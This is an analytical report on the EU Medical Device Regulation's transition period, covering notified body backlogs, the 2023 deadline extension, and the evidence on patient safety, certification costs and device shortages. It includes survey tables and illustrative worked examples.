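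The Austrian National Public Health Institute has also published notified bodies' views of whole applications before content review. In October 2022, 10 of 32 bodies said that more than half of submissions had satisfactory documents. In February 2026, 14 of 52 said so, a slightly smaller share. If manufacturers had only needed more time, the share should have risen. It may not have risen because the least prepared companies applied last. Many applicants are also small. In October 2024, 36 of 50 bodies said that small and medium-sized companies made up more than 70% of their clients.

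Notified bodies rarely refused poor applications. By the end of February 2026, they had refused 989 of 31,902 applications, or about 3%, so an incomplete file usually led to questions and a longer assessment. The Commission's breakdown by reason counts 1,149 refusals, perhaps because a body can give several reasons for one refusal. Of these, 54.9% concerned products outside the body's scope, which is weak evidence that manufacturers were unprepared. Incomplete applications accounted for 15.6%, and mistakes about a product's legal status or risk class for another 12.9%.

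### Two papers in one summer

On 13 June 2022 the national authorities in the MDCG put the responsibility on manufacturers. Eglovitch (2022) reported their paper, MDCG 2022-11, as a warning in *MDCG urges manufacturers to use MDR transition period wisely*. The paper, *Notice to manufacturers to ensure timely compliance with MDR requirements* (MDCG, 2022), said that companies should not treat the transition as a "grace period". Companies that missed the deadline could expect leniency only if they had made all reasonable efforts, which included applying at least a year before their old certificate expired.

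The MDCG supported its criticism with two figures. In April 2022, 75% of notified bodies said that more than half of submissions were incomplete. The MDCG also wrote that notified bodies had refused nearly 37% of applications as incomplete, according to data from December 2021. This second figure is hard to believe as it stands, because by October 2022 notified bodies had refused fewer than 3% of applications for any reason, and only 24 applications for being incomplete. The MDCG may have meant 37% of refusals, or included files that notified bodies sent back before registering them.

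The advice to apply a year ahead was also too optimistic. Assessments usually took 13 to 18 months, so a company that applied one year before expiry would probably have run out of time.

Beddoe-Rosendo, Heaysman and colleagues (2023), in *Medical device regulatory challenges in the UK are affecting innovation*, criticised the MDCG for blaming manufacturers without recognising that notified bodies had become a bottleneck. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the MDCG warned that notified bodies might not be able to assess all the files in early 2024. But it gave the problem one sentence and concluded that manufacturers should hurry.

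The day after the notice appeared, EU health ministers asked the MDCG for urgent solutions. Ten weeks later the MDCG published MDCG 2022-14, the paper with 19 measures, and acknowledged in it "significant and urgent challenges" in both notified body capacity and manufacturers' readiness. Beddoe-Rosendo and colleagues attribute the change to pressure from industry and healthcare professionals. The ministers' request was the immediate trigger, but the ministers had probably heard from the same people.

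Several of the measures removed work that the authorities had created. Thirty-three full re-examinations of notified bodies were due between 2022 and 2024, and the MDCG supported postponing each body's first re-examination from three years after designation to up to five. It promised to review its guidance to find tasks that the MDR did not require, such as uploading translations that nobody at the notified body had checked. It also asked notified bodies to reuse evidence from their assessments under the directives where that evidence was still sound.

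According to Beddoe-Rosendo and colleagues, several critical measures were still outstanding a year later. In November 2023 the authorities reissued their June warning as the MDCG's *Notice to manufacturers and notified bodies to ensure timely compliance* (2023), this time addressing both groups.

### The authorities' share of the blame

Companies could not always know what a complete application looked like. Taylor Wessing's *Has the MDCG found the answer to the slow rate of MDR* (2022) argued that interpretations of the law varied between notified bodies and even within them, which might explain some of the incomplete applications. Companies also complained that bodies were slow to respond. The Austrian institute's figures for February 2026 are consistent with varying interpretations, as 15 bodies considered fewer than a quarter of submissions complete, while two considered more than three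 quarters complete. Differences between their clients may explain part of that gap, but some bodies may also ask more of applicants.

Guidance was supposed to reduce such differences. The MDCG's working groups approve documents by consensus, and the Commission found that this delayed answers to manufacturers' questions. Only 41.2% of respondents to its public consultation thought the guidance made the MDR legally clearer. *Recommendations on the use of Guidance Documents* (2022), by MedTech Europe, the main European trade association for device makers, noted that authorities were increasingly using informal publications to interpret or elaborate on the law. The MDCG acknowledged part of the problem in August 2022, when it wrote that notified bodies should not normally apply new guidance to applications already under way.

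Some decisions took even longer than guidance. National authorities take 347 days on average to consult each other on whether a borderline product counts as a medical device, or which class it belongs to. The European Commission's minutes, *Meeting of the Medical Devices Coordination Group (MDCG)* (2022), record its representative acknowledging that the Commission had also missed a legal deadline for technical specifications covering products without a medical purpose, such as dermal fillers. Devices that contain a medicine need an opinion from a medicines authority, and in 2022 only 14 of those authorities appeared to be accepting requests for one.

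Earlier advice might have helped manufacturers. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the regulator for feedback before applying. European notified bodies can explain the rules and exchange technical information, but they must not act as consultants to companies they will later assess. The MDCG encouraged them to hold "structured dialogues" with applicants. Of the bodies that held these dialogues, 75.7% estimated that they shortened assessments by less than a quarter or not at all.

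These delays are a fair excuse for a company that had to redo part of its file, but a poor one for a company that had not started by 2022. By then the MDR's text had been public for five years, and its requirements for more clinical evidence and closer monitoring after sale were clear enough for a company to begin collecting data.

### When waiting pays

A manufacturer in 2022 had good reason to think that the May 2024 deadline might move. Legislators had already given some class I devices four more years, postponed the MDR by a year and extended the transition for laboratory tests. Whether waiting made sense depended on what the company would save if the deadline moved, what it would lose if it did not, and how likely a move was.

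Call the saving S, the loss L and the probability of an extension p. On average, waiting pays if p × S is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as

p > L ÷ (S + L).

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company earns €450,000 a year from a device under its old certificate. Under an MDR certificate it would earn €400,000, because the yearly upkeep costs more. The new certificate costs €300,000, whether the company pays now or later.

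- If the company waits and the deadline moves by four years, it avoids the extra upkeep for four years and saves 4 × €50,000 = €200,000.
- If it waits and the deadline holds, it cannot sell the device for 18 months and loses 1.5 × €400,000 = €600,000.

Ignoring interest, waiting is worthwhile only if the probability of an extension is above 75% (600,000 ÷ 800,000). A cautious company would apply now.

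Manufacturers who answered a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute in early 2026 reported average costs of about €195,000 for a first product certificate and €89,000 for a quality system certificate. The medians were roughly half as high.

A shortage of notified bodies gives even a well-prepared company less reason to hurry, because its certificate may still come too late. Suppose the queue is so long that a company applying now has only an even chance of being certified in time. Waiting then adds only about €300,000 to its expected loss, and the threshold falls to 300,000 ÷ 500,000 = 60%.

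For a product with small sales, waiting may carry no risk. If a device earns €80,000 a year under the old certificate and would earn €30,000 under the new one, the company would need ten years to recover the €300,000. It will probably drop the device at the deadline anyway, so it loses nothing by waiting for an extension. An extension would give it four more years of sales, worth €320,000.

The probability of an extension also depends on what other companies do. Each company that waits adds to the number of devices that would leave the market at the deadline, which makes the deadline harder for legislators to enforce. If enough companies wait, an extension becomes almost certain.

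Manufacturers also had reasons to certify early. In December 2022, *European Council members support proposal to delay MDR deadlines* (Al-Faruque, 2022) quoted two specialists who said that companies with MDR certificates could concentrate on improving their products and would find exporting easier, and that some hospitals already asked for MDR certification. But they added that manufacturers still selling under the directives might benefit from an extension because they could postpone the cost.

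### Did companies wait?

The clearest sign that manufacturers were unprepared is the rush to apply before 26 May 2024, the deadline for keeping the extension that legislators had granted in 2023. Figures from the Austrian National Public Health Institute show how much applications and signed agreements increased every two months.

| Period | New MDR applications | New agreements with notified bodies |
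|---|---|---|
| September–October 2023 | 1,277 | 921 |
| November–December 2023 | 1,427 | 655 |
| January–February 2024 | 1,336 | 616 |
| March–April 2024 | 2,849 | 1,322 |
| May–June 2024 | 2,944 | 1,717 |
| July–August 2024 | 818 | 1,032 |
| September–October 2024 | 1,197 | 1,334 |

Applications more than doubled in the last months before the deadline and then fell by 72%. Between March and June 2024, notified bodies received about 3,100 more applications than they would have at the earlier pace, or 12% of all applications received by then. Part of the increase may have other causes, since five more bodies joined the survey in those months and the totals include requests to change existing certificates.

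Annual figures show a smaller increase. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) reports that its members received 4,924 applications in 2023 and 6,396 in 2024, while the number of designated members grew from 32 to 39.

The lawyer Erik Vollebregt had predicted the rush in a March 2023 interview with MedTech Dive. He warned that some manufacturers who applied just before the deadline might wait more than four years for their certificates. Yet RAPS's *Notified bodies concerned with dearth of MDR, IVDR* (2024) reports that days before the deadline, the consultant Gert Bos was still asking why so few applications were coming in.

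Manufacturers' own answers also suggest that many acted late. In October 2023, 20% of those surveyed needed an agreement with a notified body and did not have one. A year later, after the deadline for signing, the share was 4%, although the second sample was much smaller.

This shows that many companies used most of the time they had, but it does not prove that in 2021 or 2022 they were counting on an extension. By the time of the rush, their old certificates would remain valid until 2027 or 2028 if they applied by May 2024, so applying earlier brought little advantage.

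The evidence from before the extension is mixed. To have a certificate by May 2024, a manufacturer typically had to sign with a notified body by early 2023 and begin preparing its application up to a year before that, and too few did. But applications rose from about 320 a month between April and October 2022 to about 540 a month between October 2022 and March 2023, just as an extension was becoming likely. If companies had only been waiting for the deadline to move, applications might have slowed at that point. However, the extension's planned conditions gave companies a reason to apply, and more notified bodies had become available.

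Some companies had tried and failed to find a notified body. Enzyme's *MDCG warning letter to industry*, a blog post by a software vendor, cites a survey in which as many as 30% of small and medium-sized companies had no access to one designated under the MDR. This is weak evidence, because respondents to such surveys often want the rules relaxed. But a case from Britain, which has its own approval system, shows how companies could end up without access. A team at King's College London was developing software for planning operations, and none of the three suitable approval bodies was taking new customers. The team removed the software's measuring function so that the product would not need an approval body. Counts of applications don't distinguish companies that could not find a body from companies that chose to wait.

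### From a warning to a new law

Pressure for more time grew during 2022, and it came from inside the regulatory system as well as from companies. In July MedTech Europe published a survey in which more than half of manufacturers said they planned to cut their product ranges. The Biomedical Alliance in Europe, which represents medical societies, published a survey in which clinicians expressed concern about the availability of devices. On 24 August representatives of the groups affected told the MDCG that it would need measures beyond the existing law. The next day several national authorities said that the 19 measures would not be enough and asked for back-up plans, including possible legislation.

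At the health ministers' meeting on 9 December, the health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides, proposed moving the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. She warned of "a risk of shortages of life-saving medical devices". Ministers overwhelmingly supported the plan. Malta's representative wanted to give every device until 2028, to avoid confusion. The new law was in force 101 days after the meeting, about a tenth of the average time taken to designate a notified body.

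Most critics accepted that an extension was necessary but objected to its design. Specialists quoted by Al-Faruque feared that the two new deadlines would create two waves of work that would recur every five years as certificates came up for renewal. They also expected more disputes about risk classes, since a device's class now determined its deadline. Beddoe-Rosendo and colleagues wondered whether regulators were "solely kicking the can down the road". Vollebregt thought abolishing the sell-off date might leave some old devices on sale for decades.

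Vollebregt also criticised the Dutch health minister, Ernst Kuipers, for responding to the new law by urging manufacturers to get certified as quickly as possible. Vollebregt pointed out that once a company has applied, the speed depends on the notified body. A spokesperson replied that the transition could succeed only if all parties took responsibility.

### How much was lobbying?

The warnings about supply were well founded. The main figures came from the Commission's own surveys of notified bodies. At their pace in early 2023, these bodies could not have replaced the old certificates in time. Even if they had immediately approved every application received by October 2022, most old certificates would probably have had no replacement.

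The campaign's figures were less reliable. After the Council's vote, MedTech Europe said that more than 500,000 certifications were still to be completed. Only about 21,000 old certificates were still valid, so the group was presumably counting individual products. Al-Faruque reported that Kyriakides spoke of around 23,000 devices at risk, but this was roughly the number of certificates, each of which can cover many devices. Taylor Wessing wrote in 2022 that clinical evidence requirements were leading companies to discontinue around 33% of devices. If that was right, it was a reason to change the requirements, since a later deadline would only postpone the withdrawals.

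The extension was about as long as notified bodies needed. Between March 2023 and February 2026 they issued 15,059 MDR certificates, or about 430 a month. At that pace, replacing the 21,376 old certificates that were valid in March 2023 would take just over four years, until about May 2027. This is only a rough check, because many new certificates did not replace an old one. A firmer deadline might also have brought in applications sooner and raised the pace.

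The case for covering every device was weaker. A hospital can manage without one brand of bandage if it has ten others, but may have no substitute for a particular heart valve for infants. A narrower law could have protected only devices without an alternative, and the MDR already allowed national authorities to exempt individual products in the interest of public health. However, they granted only about 750 exemptions in roughly five years, while more than 17,000 certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. To decide which devices to protect, authorities would also have needed to know which ones were on the market and which ones patients could not do without. EUDAMED was meant to help identify the devices on the market, but it was not ready. In 2025 the Commission still had no reliable baseline for estimating how many devices might disappear, or how many of those losses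 would be unacceptable.

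## What did the delays do to patient safety?

The 2023 extension let manufacturers keep selling implants and other devices that no notified body had yet reviewed under the MDR. These legacy devices were exempt from most of the MDR's rules on getting a product to market. The rules on monitoring a product after sale had applied to them since May 2021 and stayed in force.

### Which protections legislators postponed

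The MDCG (2024) goes through the MDR article by article and marks which duties cover legacy devices. The main ones for patients are these:

| Protection | Devices certified under the MDR | Legacy devices |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical evaluation to the MDR's standard | Yes | Not until the manufacturer seeks an MDR certificate |
| Fresh review by a notified body designated under the MDR | Yes | Not until the manufacturer seeks an MDR certificate |
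| Unique device identifier | Yes | No |
| Public summary of safety and clinical performance, for class III devices and implants | Yes | No |
| Card telling patients which implant they have | Yes | Only where national law requires one |
| Reporting of serious incidents and corrective actions | Yes | Yes, since May 2021 |
| Post-market surveillance by the manufacturer, with regular reports | Yes | Yes, since May 2021 |
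| Market surveillance by national authorities | Yes | Yes, since May 2021 |
| Quality management system that meets the MDR | Yes, certified | Since May 2024, not yet certified |

The clinical evaluation and the fresh review matter most for patient safety. A legacy device relies on the evidence that satisfied a notified body under the directives, which was sometimes only a claim that the device resembled another one. Since May 2024, the manufacturer's quality system has had to address how the device will meet the new requirements, but the manufacturer need not yet have done the new clinical evaluation or set up the risk management process that the MDR prescribes.

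Monitoring also depends on the old risk class. If software was in class I under the directives, its manufacturer writes only the simpler surveillance report for that class, even if the MDR moves the software to a higher class.

The missing identifiers make recalls harder. If a batch of legacy hip implants turns out to be faulty, hospitals have to trace patients through lot numbers and their own records, as they did before 2021. Patients have lost less from the exemption on safety summaries, because manufacturers publish few of them for new devices either. In a survey for the European Commission's evaluation, manufacturers said they had published 927, or 27%, of their summaries for medical devices. The Commission could not tell whether this was because the EUDAMED database is unfinished.

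The European Parliament and Council of the EU wrote in the 2023 act that they were extending the transition "without lowering current quality or safety requirements". This is accurate, since legacy devices must still comply with the directives. But legislators had replaced the directives because they thought those requirements were too weak.

The 2020 postponement, by contrast, also delayed the new monitoring duties by a year for every device on the market. In the meantime, manufacturers reported incidents under the directives, which member states applied inconsistently.

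### What the incident figures show

The European Commission scored the effectiveness of the new rules in five areas, and only monitoring after sale received a clearly positive score. Between 2022 and 2024, reports of serious incidents with medical devices rose by over 20% and periodic safety reports by over 30%. Reports of field safety corrective actions, in which a manufacturer recalls, modifies or issues a warning about devices already in use, rose by about 1%. National authorities checked more than eight times as many product samples as before the MDR applied, but they did not carry out more on-site inspections, and fewer than a quarter of their inspection reports had a matching final report.

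Many of these figures come from a survey that authorities in only 18 of 30 countries answered. The period of the increases is also unclear, because an annex to the evaluation dates them to 2017–2024 instead of 2022–2024.

Even exact figures would be hard to interpret, because the number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. A 20% rise in reports could mean that incidents rose by 20% and the reported share stayed the same, or that incidents fell by 10% and the reported share rose by a third (0.9 × 1.33 ≈ 1.2).

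The number of incident reports also depends on how many devices are in use. The European market has grown by about 6% a year over the past decade, measured in manufacturers' prices. If use grew at the same rate, it rose by 12% from 2022 to 2024, and incident reports per device rose by about 7%. But if the increase in reports took place from 2017 to 2024, use rose by 50% and reports per device fell by about a fifth. On this assumption, whether reports per device rose or fell depends on which years the increase covers. Neither result is a real estimate, because rising prices account for part of the market's growth.

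The Commission concludes that it cannot tell whether devices became more or less safe or whether reporting changed. Most devices on the market are still legacy devices. Because the figures do not separate these from devices with an MDR certificate, the figures cannot show whether unreviewed devices failed more often.

Most people who file reports say their reporting habits have not changed. Only 26 of 170 manufacturers told the Commission they were submitting more incident reports than under the directives, and 3 of 46 healthcare respondents said they were reporting more safety issues than in 2017. The Commission suggests that a few manufacturers may account for much of the increase in reports. Many incidents probably still go unreported, since only 15 of 32 healthcare respondents knew how to report a problem with a medical device.

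Reports have risen sharply before without an obvious rise in danger. A systematic review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, describes a study by Heneghan and colleagues of device recalls in the United Kingdom. Manufacturers there issued 62 safety notices in 2006 and 757 in 2010, a twelvefold increase. Over the same years, the British regulator's alerts about critical safety problems stayed between 73 and 100 a year.

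Counting safety notices across countries is also difficult. In *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators*, Ren, Baruffini and colleagues (2026) collected 956 notices that appeared in 20 countries between 2014 and 2024. They had to query each national website separately because EUDAMED does not yet hold these notices. Removing duplicates left 121, many of which only updated an earlier notice. The most common problems were electrical faults, including battery faults, and software faults. The study does not distinguish legacy devices from MDR-certified ones, and no published study seems to compare their recall rates.

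The European Commission also records that no major safety crisis has occurred since the new rules were introduced. This is only mildly reassuring, because the PIP fraud went on for years before it was discovered, and an implant that wears out after ten years would not yet have caused a scandal.

### Evidence on weaker review before sale

The most direct evidence on the risks of lighter review comes from the time of the directives, when companies often launched new devices in Europe first. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) examined 27 newly approved cardiovascular devices. European approval came three to seven years before US approval, and only seven of the devices had US approval.

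Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, tested whether early approval was associated with more safety problems. They identified 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 approved first in the United States.

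The groups differed in other ways, so Hwang and colleagues adjusted for device type, company size and several other factors. After adjustment, devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

The study does not prove that weaker review caused the difference. Companies may have taken their riskier products to Europe because approval was easier there. The group approved first in the EU also includes 103 devices without any US approval, and companies may have abandoned some of these. A recall also does not always mean that patients were harmed, since it can concern packaging or a label.

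The result is even harder to apply to the 2023 extension, because Hwang and colleagues compared the directives with American rules, not with the MDR. American review has gaps too. *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on device registries, notes that one US route to market requires only "substantial equivalence" to an earlier product. The study also covered new devices, whereas every legacy device has been approved since before May 2021, so designs that fail quickly have probably failed already.

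That last point is the best argument for leaving legacy devices on sale, and many companies and health providers made a similar one to the European Commission. But years on the market reveal slow failures only if somebody follows the patients. In a survey for the Commission, 23 of 45 notified bodies said that fewer than half of the manufacturers of class III and implantable devices carried out their clinical follow-up as planned.

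The original evidence for such devices was often thin, at least in public. CORE-MD, a research project that the EU funded to advise regulators, reviewed 641 studies of 114 high-risk devices. Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, give these results:

| Type of device | Devices reviewed | Studies that were randomised trials | Studies published when the device was approved |
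|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 71 | 19% | 9% |
| Orthopaedic | 30 | 9% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 13 | 29% | 18% |

For orthopaedic devices, the median time from the first patient in a study to the first publication was ten years. Small trials also weaken the evidence for children's devices. Another CORE-MD review, *Evidence from clinical trials on high-risk medical devices in children*, found 99 trials, and 64% of them had fewer than 100 participants.

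Hwang and colleagues found that, years after approval, results of the main trial had been published for only 37 of 75 major innovations. Notified bodies may have seen unpublished data on the other 38, in which case the figure overstates how little was known at approval. Outsiders can't check, because notified bodies keep their assessment reports confidential.

How much a review under the MDR adds is also uncertain. According to Fraser and colleagues, the MDR requires "sufficient" clinical evidence without making clear what is sufficient, and EU guidance does not specify which kinds of study each type of device needs. A manufacturer may therefore get an MDR certificate for an implant without a randomised trial. The signs of improvement so far are modest. Of 32 healthcare respondents to the Commission's consultation, 14 agreed that more clinical data on devices was available than in 2017, and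 13 agreed that its quality was better.

### Devices that stay and devices that vanish

Without the extension, many legacy devices would have left the market, at least for a time. Judging the extension therefore requires comparing how patients fare with an unreviewed device to how the same patients would fare without it. Some would get a certified alternative, and others would get nothing comparable.

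Here is an example with invented numbers. Each year 10,000 patients receive a legacy implant, and 2% of them suffer serious harm. With a certified alternative the figure would be 1%, and without any implant it would be 10%. Call the share of patients who could get the alternative c. If the legacy implant disappears, the share of patients who suffer harm changes from 2% to

1% × c + 10% × (1 − c).

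Keeping the implant and withdrawing it cause equal harm when about 89% of patients can switch to the competitor. If 95% can switch, withdrawing it leads to 145 cases of harm, compared with 200 if it is kept. If only 80% can switch, withdrawing it leads to 280. So a device twice as risky as its competitor can still be worth keeping if enough patients can't get the competitor.

Gandjour (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, attempted such a comparison for Germany. Official German reports attribute about 17 deaths a year to medical devices. Gandjour considers this far too low and estimates the true figure at 300 to 2,500, partly by scaling British and American numbers to Germany's population. Gandjour then assumes that the MDR prevents three quarters of these deaths, or 225 to 1,875 a year.

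On the other side are the deaths that follow when useful devices leave the market. Gandjour estimates them as

D × w × [b × v × (1 − c₁) + (1 − b) × (1 − v) × (1 − c₂)].

Withdrawals of devices cause an estimated 163 to 1,884 additional deaths a year, and delays in certification cause a one-off 700 to 4,200. The estimate for withdrawals depends on the number of deaths that devices prevent each year (D, 19,000 in the central case) and the share of devices withdrawn (w). Niche products, such as those for children, provide a share b of the total benefit and make up a share v of the withdrawals. Other products can replace a share c₁ of the withdrawn niche products and a share c₂ of the rest.

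Gandjour concludes that under central assumptions the MDR is consistent with fewer device-related deaths in the long run, although withdrawals and delays can offset this at first. However, the 75% reduction is assumed rather than measured. The annual ranges for lives saved and lives lost are also almost identical, so the model does little to show whether the MDR saves lives on balance.

The formula also seems to understate the losses. Suppose all products are equally useful, none can be replaced, and niche products make up half of all products and half of the withdrawals. Withdrawing 10% of products should then remove 10% of the benefit, but the formula gives 5%.

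The model compares the MDR with the old directives, not with an MDR that kept its original deadlines. The extension postponed part of both the safety gain and the device withdrawals.

### What patients and clinicians wanted

Five patient organisations and three consumer organisations were among the 393 respondents who told the European Commission that the stricter new laws had made devices less available. Patient organisations also pointed out that clinical evidence on rare diseases is hard to gather because there are few people to study. According to the evaluation, shortages most affect children, patients with rare diseases and people who need implants in unusual sizes.

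Clinicians were similarly divided. Healthcare professionals and insurers asked the Commission to maintain robust safety standards but simplify assessment for devices that serve few patients. In the position paper *From evidence to care delivery*, Germany's scientific medical societies describe the MDR as a means to more transparency and safety, but see "numerous hurdles" in putting it into clinical practice. Meanwhile, many hospitals were reporting shortages.

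A patient advocate could argue against a general extension on the grounds that patients whose implant had plenty of certified competitors bore the risk of an outdated review for no benefit. A children's heart surgeon could reply that if a narrower extension wrongly left out one irreplaceable device, a child could die within weeks, while the danger from an old implant is usually smaller and spread over years.

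CORE-MD, whose members included clinicians and patients' representatives, proposed a compromise for new devices. Fraser and colleagues recommend more randomised trials and full publication of results as the general rule. For breakthrough devices and those for rare conditions, regulators could accept less evidence at first if the device meets a serious need defined by independent experts and the manufacturer then carries out confirmatory studies. The 2023 extension made no such distinction and did not require any new clinical data in the meantime.

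The extension probably prevented more harm than it caused where a device had no substitute. Where certified alternatives were plentiful, it probably made patients somewhat less safe, though the evidence does not suggest a large effect. The overall effect depends on how many patients are in each situation, which nobody has measured.

### The missing data

Notified bodies already hold the most useful information. By February 2026 they had issued about 18,000 MDR certificates, many of them for devices that had been on sale for years. Their files should show how often the new review led a manufacturer to change a device, restrict its use or withdraw it for safety reasons. If such actions were rare, the postponement did patients little harm. Authorities could collect these counts without publishing any confidential report.

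Measuring the effect on patient safety would also require separate incident rates for legacy and MDR-certified devices. Manufacturers state their sales volumes in the periodic safety reports, so authorities could calculate incidents per device sold. A simple comparison would still mislead if the most careful manufacturers obtained their certificates first, because the remaining legacy devices would look worse for reasons unrelated to the review. Better evidence would come from following the same model before and after certification, or from hip and knee replacement registries, which record how often surgeons have to replace an implant.

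The harm from devices that are no longer sold is harder to trace, because incident reports do not cover patients who never received an implant. To trace it, hospitals would have to record which operations they cancelled or postponed for lack of a device, what they used instead and how those patients fared.

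## What did the delays do to companies and the supply of devices?

Companies complain about the cost of the MDR and hospitals about shortages, but most of the available figures reflect the stricter law rather than its postponement. Separating the two means comparing three situations: the old directives continuing, the MDR with its May 2024 deadline, and the MDR with the extensions. The effect of the law is the difference between the first two, and the effect of the delay is the difference between the last two. Surveys since 2023 cover only the third situation. A company that drops a product because a new certificate costs too much is reacting to the law, even if the delay lets it keep selling the product under the old certificate until 2028.

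### What a certificate costs

For its 2025 evaluation, the European Commission asked manufacturers what they had spent on their first MDR certificate and on their latest one. For the most common type of quality-system certificate, the average was €641,878 for the first and €882,988 for the latest. The Commission takes these sums to include technical documentation, clinical data and staff time. Notified bodies' fees were far lower, at €43,417 and €48,968. Manufacturers reported much smaller totals when the Austrian National Public Health Institute asked a similar question in early 2026.

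| Average cost per certificate | 2025 evaluation, first certificate | 2025 evaluation, latest certificate | 2026 survey, first certificate | 2026 survey, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality system, total | €641,878 | €882,988 | €88,867 | €50,000 |
| Quality system, fees only | €43,417 | €48,968 | €56,872 | €32,500 |
| Product, total | €616,981 | €385,617 | €194,785 | €100,000 |
| Product, fees only | €75,532 | €68,309 | €83,782 | €50,000 |

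The fees are similar in both surveys, so the difference is in what companies spend internally. The Austrian institute left out answers that put quality-system costs above €1 million, and three quarters of the companies in its survey had fewer than 250 employees. It also asked for "direct" costs, which some companies may have read as excluding the cost of their own staff.

A few very large answers can also distort the Commission's averages. For laboratory tests under the IVDR, five companies reported paying an average of €1,205,458 for a first quality-system certificate. One of them had paid €5.5 million for a certificate covering many devices, and the other four averaged €131,823. A typical small manufacturer of medical devices therefore probably paid much less than €641,878.

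The figures also don't show that certificates are becoming more expensive. Only 25 companies reported the cost of their first quality-system certificate, while 56 reported the cost of their latest, so the two averages cover different groups. The average cost of product certificates fell by more than a third.

In the Commission's survey, manufacturers also spent an average of €73,244 a year maintaining a quality-system certificate and €48,503 a year maintaining a product certificate. Clinical evaluations cost from about €28,000 for reusable surgical instruments to €250,000 for class III devices. These figures exclude new clinical investigations, which tend to cost more.

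Manufacturers also needed certificates and clinical evaluations before 2021, under the directives. Nobody collected comparable figures then, so it is unclear how much of this spending the MDR added.

The extensions mostly postponed companies' compliance costs, and removed them for products that companies retire before the new deadlines. But the EUDAMED database was late, and until its use became mandatory, some manufacturers also had to register in several national databases, which took them several working days a year.

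### Large and small companies

Large manufacturers paid 2.65 times as much as small and medium-sized ones for their latest quality-system certificate, but the cost can still be a larger share of a small company's sales. For example, if a company with annual sales of €5 million pays €200,000 and one with sales of €500 million pays €530,000, the certificate costs the first 4% of a year's sales and the second about 0.1%.

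To compare the real burdens, the Commission would have needed to know each company's sales, how many products its certificate covered and how risky they were. It acknowledges that its data did not allow this comparison and did not show whether company size or device risk explained the difference in cost. Its conclusion that small companies bear a disproportionate share of the costs therefore rests mainly on what companies and other interested parties said. Of the 393 respondents who reported reduced availability of devices, 132 mentioned disproportionate effects on small companies and niche products.

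The conclusion is still plausible, because much of the compliance work is the same however many units a company sells. A manufacturer that sells 200 implants a year has to recover the cost of its clinical evaluation from those 200 sales, while a competitor with the same kind of implant may have 20,000. But the law creates this disadvantage, and delaying it gave some relief to small companies that already had a product on the market.

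### Shortages and withdrawals

Almost 60% of healthcare professionals told the European Commission that they had experienced device shortages in the previous three years, and 61% of European hospital pharmacists reported them in their hospitals. These figures do not show how many of the shortages were due to the MDR. Supply chains and demand also changed during those years, and the 2023 extension allowed most old devices to stay on sale. The Commission concludes that it cannot yet credibly estimate how much the new laws alone have affected availability.

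Reasons for permanent withdrawals are easier to trace. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's 2026 survey, 73 of 152 device manufacturers (48%) had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021. They could give several reasons:

| Reason for stopping supply | Manufacturers (of 73) |
|---|---|
| Revenue did not justify the cost of approval under the MDR | 46 |
| Low sales volumes | 37 |
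| Low profitability | 19 |
| Updated or new products will replace the device | 16 |
| End of the product's life cycle | 14 |
| Increased production costs | 3 |
| Supply chain disruption | 2 |
| Lack of raw materials or components | 2 |

The cost of approval was a major reason, though manufacturers would have dropped some of these products anyway, because they regularly replace old models. The survey also counts companies rather than products, so a company that dropped one size of catheter counts the same as one that closed a whole product line.

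The evidence on orphan devices, which serve small groups of patients, is mixed. According to a 2024 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, only 52% of manufacturers intended to transfer their orphan devices to the MDR, and 29% planned to transfer none. But in the Austrian survey, only 5 of the 73 manufacturers that had stopped supplying devices said that orphan or niche devices were affected.

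Both figures could be right, because MedTech Europe asked about plans and the Austrian institute asked about products that had already gone. The institute also referred companies to a narrow definition, under which an orphan device is for a condition affecting at most 12,000 people a year in the EU and must offer something that existing alternatives do not. MedTech Europe represents companies that want lighter rules, so its members had a reason to emphasise the danger. But the transition has not ended, so a manufacturer that does not intend to certify an orphan device may still be selling it under its old certificate.

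Official notices suggest that serious interruptions have been rare so far. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities of interruptions in advance. By the time of the Commission's evaluation, authorities had received about 40 warnings, of which about a third, or roughly 13, concerned devices without alternatives. Even one such case can matter a great deal to patients, but 13 is few given the share of hospitals reporting shortages. This may be because many shortages are less serious, or because manufacturers do not report all the serious ones.

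Manufacturers have also withdrawn laboratory tests. In the Austrian survey, 30 of 49 manufacturers had stopped supplying some tests since 2022, though none said that orphan or niche tests were affected. Hospitals that develop their own tests may face larger gaps. One large university hospital reported that it had developed about half of its tests itself and that 70% of these had no alternative on the market.

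The Commission believes the extensions eased the immediate risk of shortages but did little about the underlying obstacles. This fits the reasons manufacturers gave. The extra time has probably only postponed the withdrawal of products with low sales.

### Cancelled products in digital health

*Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* (Svempe, 2026) is a study of companies whose medical device is software. In April 2025 Svempe emailed all 691 addresses that EUDAMED listed for such manufacturers and, after two reminders, had 35 replies, 31 of them from small and medium-sized companies.

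Of the 26 companies that had planned to launch a new product, six had cancelled a launch because of the MDR. Of the 23 that had ever had more than one product, eight had discontinued at least one. Six companies had withdrawn or were withdrawing at least one product from the EU market while still selling it elsewhere. Svempe describes these six as exiting the EU market, but the question did not cover whether they were leaving it altogether. Ten companies were planning to close down or at least considering it.

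These results are alarming but very uncertain. Even if the 26 companies were a random sample, the true share that had cancelled a launch could be between about 11% and 42%. The sample was probably not random, since only about 5% of the companies replied and those with complaints had more reason to do so. Companies that had already closed could not reply, which may bias the results in the other direction.

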